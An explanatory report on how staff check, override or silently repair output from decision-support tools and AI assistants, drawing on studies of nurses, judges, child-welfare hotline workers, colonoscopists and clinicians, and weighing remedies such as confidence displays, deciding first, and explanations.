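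When the policy required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses that got an incomplete check or none. The estimate is imprecise because nurses skipped or cut short the check on only 231 doses, so double checking could still have reduced the odds of an error by about a third. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

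Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have chosen to, or choose to check when something looks wrong. But more careful nurses may have checked more often, in which case the second nurse's check explains less of the difference.

On the invented ward, the software is the first checker, and it misses four of the 20 deteriorating patients. If Agnes judges patients for herself and also misses 20 per cent, she and the software should together miss fewer than one of the 20, provided her misses are unrelated to the software's. If she looks at the screen first and relaxes when there is no alert, so that she misses 45 per cent of the deteriorating patients the software missed, together they miss nearly two.

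Agnes and the software can also go wrong for the same reason, even if she makes up her mind first. If both depend on yesterday's laboratory results, she could miss the same four patients the software missed, and her check would add nothing. Going to the bedside gives her different evidence, so it is a more independent check than rereading the chart.

The Stanford and UK AI Security Institute study suggests that a second opinion can make people worse at catching mistakes. Participants caught 36.7 per cent of the mistakes on their own, but only 20.6 per cent with an AI assistant. As Illingworth explains, their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5 per cent alone, and 61.7 or 64.5 per cent depending on the assistant), because they also accepted more of the correct answers. An employer that looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the assistant made no difference, but the assistant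 would have made results worse in a job where a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction.

### Is an unreliable tool worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without it when the aid is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, which people often leave out when they quote it. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from the low 40s to the high 90s, so an employer can't use 70 per cent as a pass mark.

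Ruth could not use this estimate to justify ignoring the ward's software either. The estimate applies to all of an aid's judgements, not just its alerts, and about 90 per cent of the software's judgements were correct.

People may also benefit from a less accurate aid if they can see the raw data, because they can use the aid to decide where to look and then judge for themselves. The air traffic controllers could compare alerts with the radar display. The students whose miss-prone aid was right in only 60 per cent of trials could read the gauge themselves, though their tracking suffered. Raw data helps a nurse with ten patients only if she has time to look at it.

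### How long does checking AI work take?

OpenAI tested its models on office tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a spreadsheet. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes, about 27 per cent as long, to review a model's version.

The OpenAI model GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times as fast as the experts did. Experts preferred its version to the human one 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviews every version and redoes the other 61 per cent from scratch, the average time is:

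4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as with no AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, the expert would have been slower than with no AI.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because an expert can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and current models are much better than GPT-5. But as Lijo points out, if an expert still took 109 minutes to review each result, even a perfect, instant model could make this process at most 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109). Better models raise that limit only if they make review quicker or unnecessary.

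The 109 minutes is also only a rough guide to how long checking takes at work. It is how long graders took the first time they assessed a task, and they were comparing versions, not deciding whether to put their own name to one. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of serious mistakes that a reviewer might miss.

Trials of AI in real work usually time the whole job, so they do not show how much of that time went on checking. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 of their own tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. Feigh links the slowdown to an added verification step, but the trial compared only tasks with and without AI, so the extra time could have gone on writing instructions, waiting, checking or fixing.

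The result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which returning developers were 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 per cent faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, since 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

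METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, had all participants try to make the same AI training program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups had AI, so the pilot measures progress from one model to the next. It cannot show how much faster either group was than people without AI, or how long anyone spent checking.

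Feigh gives several reasons why this time is hard to budget for. Someone writing a report generally knows when it is finished, but someone checking it doesn't know whether any errors remain. Finding one starts another round of correcting and rechecking. She also cites research showing that people are less likely to fix an error they have noticed if fixing it takes a lot of work, so errors found by checking may still go uncorrected.

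People often skip checks when time is short. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes some participants in hackathons (short programming competitions) who normally had AI write code in pieces small enough to review. Under pressure, they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny, which would have looked like faster work to a manager who timed them.

Such a gain can be misleading, as an experiment on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows. The researchers chose a problem that GPT-4, the AI of the time, handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes, but 60 per cent were right. Lijo calculates that the time saved outweighed the extra errors only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. A client who had already acted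 on the wrong advice would probably lose far more time than that.

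## What happens to decisions, skills and the organisation's knowledge of its own tool?

When staff have to use a tool they distrust, they can make worse decisions as well as spend time on checks and duplicate lists. A hospital could accept the extra time if its patients got better care as a result. But decisions can get worse in at least four ways, and the evidence for these is very uneven.

| How decisions get worse | An instance on the ward | Evidence |
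|---|---|---|
| Checking takes attention from other cases | Agnes visits a patient with a false alert while the patient in bed 9 gets worse | Mostly indirect |
| Staff discard correct advice along with the wrong | Ruth dismisses the two alerts in ten that are right | Strong for bail and hiring, with important exceptions |
| Two records disagree | Agnes writes "look again at 6" on her sheet, but the official record shows "no action" | Very thin |
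| Staff lose the skill that checking needs | A nurse who has always waited for alerts no longer notices when a patient looks ill | Mixed |

### Lost attention and conflicting records

Laboratory experiments show that an unreliable aid can distract people from other work. For example, the students whose aid raised many false alarms kept looking at the gauge and steered worse. None of the workplace studies described so far measured whether checking the tool harmed staff's work on other cases.

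The nearest field measurement comes from a study of nurses that did not involve AI. Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) reports 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine American hospitals. The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to coping with failures such as missing medicines, broken equipment and wrong information. This left them less time for patients, but the researchers did not measure how patients were affected. Checking an alert is also less wasteful than hunting for a missing medicine, because a nurse who goes to the bedside learns something about the patient even if the alert is false.

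Conflicting records are probably dangerous when the next person reads only one of them. If the night doctor sees "no action" in the official record and never sees Agnes's sheet, nobody may look at the patient at six. This is a reasonable inference from how staff use private lists. However, the best-documented case of conflicting records, at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, turned out rather well. Staff there could see both records and often worked out which one to believe.

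### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

Most research on joint performance measures the overall result and doesn't separate the four routes. Whether that result counts as good depends on the comparison, because people with AI may do better than people without it but worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine measures as different as accuracy and quality, they used a standardised difference:

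g = (average of the combination − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers.

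| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly persuasive. It matters more because the 2024 result looked doubtful for a time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the combination was neither better nor worse overall in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

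Both analyses have weaknesses. Choosing whichever did better in the same experiment partly selects for luck, so the comparison is a little unfair to the combination. In the 2026 analysis, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. That analysis also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the older one is probably the better guide for risk scores and alerts like the ward's.

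The averages hide a large difference between tasks. Three tests used the same design and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Across the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

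Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This would explain why distrust helps in some jobs and hurts in others. Agnes can recognise a sick patient, so she can probably identify many of the false alerts. Someone who can't do the task can't tell good advice from bad either, and the more often they reject the AI's advice, the more accuracy they lose. As AI improves, people will be in that position on more tasks.

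Even a weak AI can help, though. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates that Llama-3.1-8B, a small and dated language model, raised people's performance by 16 percentage points on average, and that GPT-4o raised it by 24. The paper attributes these gains to people's skill in questioning the model, checking for errors and relying on it to the right degree, rather than to passive adoption. The gains are relative to people working alone, so they are compatible with the negative figures in the table.

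An employer who must keep a person in charge, for legal or ethical reasons, should care most about whether people do better with AI than without it, and they usually do. How they compare with the AI alone matters if the employer could automate the decision. Neither analysis isolates the effect of making people use a tool against their will.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

Bail decisions are good for studying overrides because judges have a single legitimate aim, which is to release most defendants before trial while minimising the number who then miss court or get arrested for a new crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommends whom to release and judges often disagree.

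The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have reduced that number to 12, the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate from 15 to 17.5 per cent. Holding the number of releases constant keeps a judge from looking unskilled just for being lenient.

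Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have done better by choosing at random. The remaining tenth beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so this group was probably about six people.

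The better judges were no more experienced than the others, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

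That last finding is uncomfortable for Agnes. Her rule about surgical patients began with one man who was seriously unwell even though the software had given him a low score. She may have found a real weakness in the software, or she may have overreacted to one memorable case. She can't tell which without counting how often the software is wrong about surgical patients and about other patients.

Overrides in hiring show a similar pattern. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the test sorted applicants into three groups, and managers could use or ignore the result. Average job tenure rose by about 15 per cent once firms used the test. Among managers faced with similar applicants, those who appeared to override the test more often made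 worse hires on average.

This evidence is weaker than the bail study's. The main measure was how long people stayed, and a manager might sensibly prefer a better worker who leaves sooner. The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, so some exceptions may reflect haste rather than a belief that the test was wrong.

Decisions can also become unfair when staff override a tool unevenly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for lenient bail in Kentucky widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some decision-makers followed them more than others. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues more generally that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm, and that discretion can introduce new bias instead of correcting existing bias.

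### Overrides that made decisions better

The best evidence on the other side comes from a fault in the risk score that Allegheny County introduced at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Soon after the introduction, some of the inputs loaded incorrectly. For example, the software could count zero earlier contacts with the authorities for a family that had several. The score on the screen was then wrong, but staff could still look up the correct records in the county's data system.

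De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared these true scores with the ones staff had seen. Staff did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. Families whose true score made an investigation mandatory were about equally likely to get one whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

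A decision that matches the corrected score may still be wrong, because the corrected score can be wrong too. But the social workers' findings from their visits also suggest that the decisions were right. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Some of these families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but many probably had an unnecessary one. Outside the highest scores, staff showed little sign of correcting overestimates. Most of the errors were small, so the accident doesn't show how staff would cope with a tool that was badly wrong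 most of the time.

Staff did take the score into account. The share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45 per cent after the tool was introduced, but they chose more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the call, read the underlying records and draw on experience from before the score existed.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that staff using the tool at the same hotline treated Black and white children more equally than the tool would have done alone. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

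| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap is 10.8 points smaller with staff in charge than with the tool alone. However, the simulated tool would have investigated 58 per cent of all children, considerably more than staff did, so unlike the bail study, this comparison is not at equal rates. The first two rows also show that the disparity in staff decisions was about the same size before the tool arrived, which suggests that staff kept their own disparity more than they corrected the tool's.

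The new data reversed one of the original findings. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it (51.0 against 46.5 per cent), and in the second it was slightly less accurate (48.4 against 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues now say nobody can draw a clear conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy here means correctly predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict, but hotline staff were often trying to judge something else, such as whether a child was in danger that day.

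A tool can also correct its users' mistakes. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced unwarranted racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. Workers may have relied on the low risk scores instead of stereotypes.

Judges and hotline staff both had information that the algorithms lacked, so extra information alone can't explain why most judges did harm while hotline staff helped. Part of the reason is that the hotline's score was wrong because of a fault in its inputs, and anyone who opened the family's file could see the true history. The bail algorithm was working normally, so a judge could improve on it only by predicting human behaviour better than it did, which is much harder. Staff are therefore more likely to be right when they override a tool because a sensor has slipped off or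 a file belongs to the wrong person than when they act on a hunch about what someone will do next.

### Do people lose the skill they need to check?

People can judge a tool's output only if they can do some of the work themselves. If they stop practising because the tool does the work, their skills may decline, which researchers call deskilling. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study, on colonoscopy, with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

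In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

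The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the doctors may have been more hurried or seen different kinds of patient. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

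The doctors also probably did not have time to lose a skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each did perhaps 40 to 60 examinations with AI during the study. If the AI did cause the fall, they may have looked less carefully on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and focused. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and probably easier to reverse.

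A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform a total of 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
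|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about 7 per cent lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, with a plausible range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31 per cent is therefore unlikely in the Norwegian setting, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors had used AI for about 180 examinations each, far more than the Polish doctors. Less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for which doctors did the examinations, almost none of that gain remained once the AI was removed.

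The two studies do not fully contradict each other. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, which a doctor looking less carefully might be most likely to miss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and all of them were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the result "a reassuring signal".

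Staff worry about losing skills more than the evidence so far justifies. A survey reported by Scientific American in July 2026 found that 70 per cent of US nurses and 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. They could still be right, because the colonoscopy studies cover a single visual skill over a few years at most, and every doctor in them had learned to do the job without AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same question about the hotline, where staff who corrected the faulty scores had made such decisions before the score existed. Nobody knows whether people hired afterwards would have done as well.

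A mandate could make deskilling more likely by removing chances to practise. The Washington subway, for example, stopped its weekly manual driving about two months before the fatal accident. Some duplicate work may therefore be useful. When Agnes ranks her patients herself, she practises the task she must do when the software fails. A manager who abolished her list as wasted effort would also lose that practice, though no study has measured how much it is worth.

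### How silent repairs make a tool look better

The Allegheny County staff offset many wrong scores, but they apparently did not discover the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted it if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score. Instead, each worker dealt with one odd case at a time, and the county did not learn from their good decisions that its software was broken.

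Tucker and Edmondson saw the same separation between fixing a problem and reporting it. In one case, a night nurse ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took some of theirs, along with a few extra sets for her colleagues. This left the other unit with less linen, and the people responsible for supplying it never heard about the shortage. Nurses did only what it took to carry on in response to 93 per cent of the problems, even though the researchers counted almost any attempt to draw attention to a problem as an exception.

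These nurses worked hard. Most of the hospitals had been chosen for their reputation for good nursing, and many nurses stayed late without pay to finish their work. They had little time to look into the causes of problems, and seven of the nine who discussed it felt gratified when they got around an obstacle. About 70 per cent of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. One said of suggestions for change, "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." Hotline staff had much the same experience when they sent in doubts about a score and got back an explanation of why it was right.

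Tucker and Edmondson call the result an "illusory equilibrium". Work appears to run smoothly because staff keep patching problems, which uses up the time and energy they would need to get the cause fixed.

With decision support, silent repairs also distort what managers believe about the tool. If managers learn of errors only through complaints and bad outcomes, then roughly:

errors managers can see = tool's error rate × share that staff miss

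If the software gets one case summary in ten wrong and caseworkers catch and fix 70 per cent of the errors, only 3 per cent of summaries go out wrong (0.1 × 0.3). A manager who doesn't know about the fixes will think the software is 97 per cent accurate. If the caseworkers correct the text after clicking "accept", the log will support that view, since it shows every summary as accepted.

The manager may then reasonably decide that the caseworkers no longer need time to check, and extend the mandate to a second office. If staff there catch only 30 per cent of errors, 7 per cent of their summaries go out wrong. The manager will probably blame the new office for misusing software that works well elsewhere, but the first office had better results because its staff did more unpaid checking.

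Researchers have observed parts of this chain in different workplaces, but nobody has followed it from beginning to end.

| Link in the chain | Observed or inferred? |
|---|---|
| The tool is wrong and staff make up for it | Observed at the child-welfare hotline |
| Staff don't report the problem | Observed by Tucker and Edmondson for missing supplies and similar failures; inferred for most AI errors |
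| The log shows normal use | Observed for nurses who scanned copied barcodes; inferred for repaired AI output |
| Managers take apparent compliance as proof that the tool works | Observed in the telecoms sales department, where staff were pretending to comply; inferred where they are repairing errors |
| Managers extend the mandate because of it | Inferred |

The last link is the most speculative. The telecoms company later based its sales work on model predictions, and its staff's pretence seems to have helped bring that about. But managers may extend a mandate because they have already paid for the software, a competitor uses it or a senior executive has promised results, and then a more accurate log might not change their minds. The first three links do harm even without the last, because the people who could fix the tool don't learn what is wrong with it.

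## What reduces both blind acceptance and hidden duplicate work?

A good remedy has to reduce both the amount of wrong output staff accept and the effort they spend on needless checks of correct output. An employer can make staff accept fewer of a tool's errors by making them suspicious of everything it produces, but they will then also check or reject more correct output. Most of the remedies that researchers have tried do better at one of these aims than the other.

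Suppose software writes 100 case summaries and gets ten wrong. A caseworker who checks 50 at random will look at about five wrong ones and 45 good ones. If a stern email about AI errors makes her check 80 at random, she will look at about eight wrong ones and 72 good ones. If the software instead marked 30 summaries as doubtful, including eight of the ten wrong ones, she could use the marks to choose which summaries to check, and would look at eight wrong ones with only 22 needless checks.

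Few experiments count needless checks directly. Most record how often people reject correct advice, which is a related but different problem, since a person can spend ten minutes checking a correct answer and then accept it.

### Showing how confident the system is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave two groups of 15 instructor pilots an automated aid for detecting and handling ice in flight. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own ability. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, which suggests they had not just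 become more suspicious.

A confidence figure helps only if the AI is right more often when the figure is high. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so a confident prediction may be wrong and a hesitant one right. People tend to follow the figure anyway. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people whether to use verdicts from an AI fact-checker that stated its certainty as a percentage. The researchers chose the eight claims so that confident verdicts were wrong as often as hesitant ones. Participants still used 63 per cent of the confident verdicts and 47 per cent of the hesitant ones.

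With practice, people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence figures. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence and predicted, over many rounds, whether its answer was right. They gradually adjusted how they interpreted the figure. But this learning depends on finding out which answers were wrong, and a nurse who clicks "no action" often doesn't find out.

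Even an accurate confidence figure may not be enough to improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which showing the model's confidence improved people's calibration but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with the model. Presumably some of them knew that an answer was doubtful but had no better one.

Confidence displays can also save time. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, they took 39 seconds per review instead of 45, and their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. But neither measure shows whether they noticed faulty outlines, because doctors who had become less careful would also have been faster and more trusting.

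### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also use "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they accept advice, for example by asking them to give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 people who had to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it.

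| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI advice at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (estimated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. But people seem to have lost nearly as much accuracy by rejecting good suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

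Professionals showed the same pattern in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when it disagreed. They took no longer than the others, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

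Once people have their own answer, their confidence in it strongly affects whether they accept the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. More confident participants were less likely to switch, even after accounting for who was right. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews often didn't change anyone's opinion if people had read the reviews first. Employers may therefore get very little value from AI advice that staff see only after they have decided.

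A trial with doctors found no clear overall advantage in having either the AI or the doctor assess a case first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they went first, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. The AI alone scored nearly 90 per cent and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial favoured doctors who went along with the AI and is weak evidence about blind acceptance.

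It did find that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Designers who want two independent answers therefore need to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers.

Newer versions of cognitive forcing have done poorly. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these groups differed significantly from people given no prompt in how often they accepted bad drafts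 or rejected good ones. The assumptions prompt worked better than the what-if prompt, but participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, so asking staff which safeguard they like is a poor way to choose one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI advice among 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent.

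On this evidence, having staff commit to a judgment before they see the tool's output can reduce acceptance of wrong output, but it doesn't reduce needless checking. Everyone has to do the task themselves every time, so the duplicate work becomes a formal requirement. That may be worthwhile where staff have evidence the software lacks, as Agnes does at the bedside.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

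Explanations often fail to stop people accepting wrong advice, and may only make it sound better. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this happens when checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers in harder mazes, where checking a suggested route was much less work than finding one, but made no difference in easy mazes. Easier explanations helped more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

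This fits the earlier rule for when checking is worth the effort, because a good explanation makes checking easier. The rule also explains why partial explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions less than full ones did in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where participants looked for shortest paths or corrected short texts. Explanations that point to specific evidence also seem to help. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, they increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12 per cent.

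Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to check answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. One group could consult the full article, another could consult the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third group saw only another AI's explanation. On average, 30 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the averages conceal very different mistakes. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. Acceptance counts everything they accepted. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy therefore leaves only the wrong answers, and gives:

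share of wrong answers accepted = ½ × (1 − (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.3)

| Participants could consult | Average time for a correct judgment | Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | Right answers rejected (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| An AI explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

When people saw the AI explanation, they worked fast and rarely rejected a right answer, but they accepted more than half of the wrong ones. When they saw retrieved paragraphs, they worked faster than with the full article and accepted no more wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones. The full text gave the best accuracy for answers that summarised several parts of an article.

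The explanation was at some disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify each answer, while participants believed it was checking whether the answer was correct. An AI that gave reasons for and against each answer might do better. But the test was fairly realistic, since many commercial tools produce fluent reasons for whatever answer they have just given.

In a more encouraging study by Warren and colleagues, explanations reduced checking without a measurable increase in errors. Among participants who got no explanations, 83 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who got them. Participants used 73 per cent of the fact-checker's correct verdicts and 36 per cent of its wrong ones, with no significant difference between those who saw explanations and those who did not.

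The two experiments probably had different results because participants could easily check the evidence in only one of them. The fact-checker's evidence was one click away, beside the explanation, and participants turned to it when the explanation looked weak. In the other experiment, the explanation replaced the article. For caseworkers, this suggests putting the relevant passage from the case file next to each sentence of the AI's summary, rather than adding a paragraph on why the summary is reliable.

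### What employers can change

Managers can change the training, targets and routines around a tool as well as its screens, since better screens don't give staff more time to look at them. Letting trainees see real failures, lowering a usage quota and holding people accountable for accuracy have each helped in at least one study. The evidence for other measures is thinner.

Before launch, a hospital can run a **silent trial**, in which the software runs on real patients but nobody sees the alerts. If nurses also write down who worries them and when, the hospital can count how many alerts were right and how many came before a nurse had noticed anything. A list like Agnes's would supply the nurses' half of the data. This is a sound way to measure a tool, and it adds little work for staff. But it can't show how people will react to the alerts, and no published comparison seems to show that staff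 rely on a tool more sensibly after a silent trial than without one.

**Local alert thresholds.** In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the software raised 114 alerts and 16 were right. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold so that the software flags 70 per cent of deteriorating patients instead of 80, and 4 per cent of stable patients instead of 10. It would then raise about 53 alerts, 14 of them right. Nurses would have 59 fewer false alerts to check, but the software would miss two more deteriorating patients. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how likely the nurses are to notice those two themselves.

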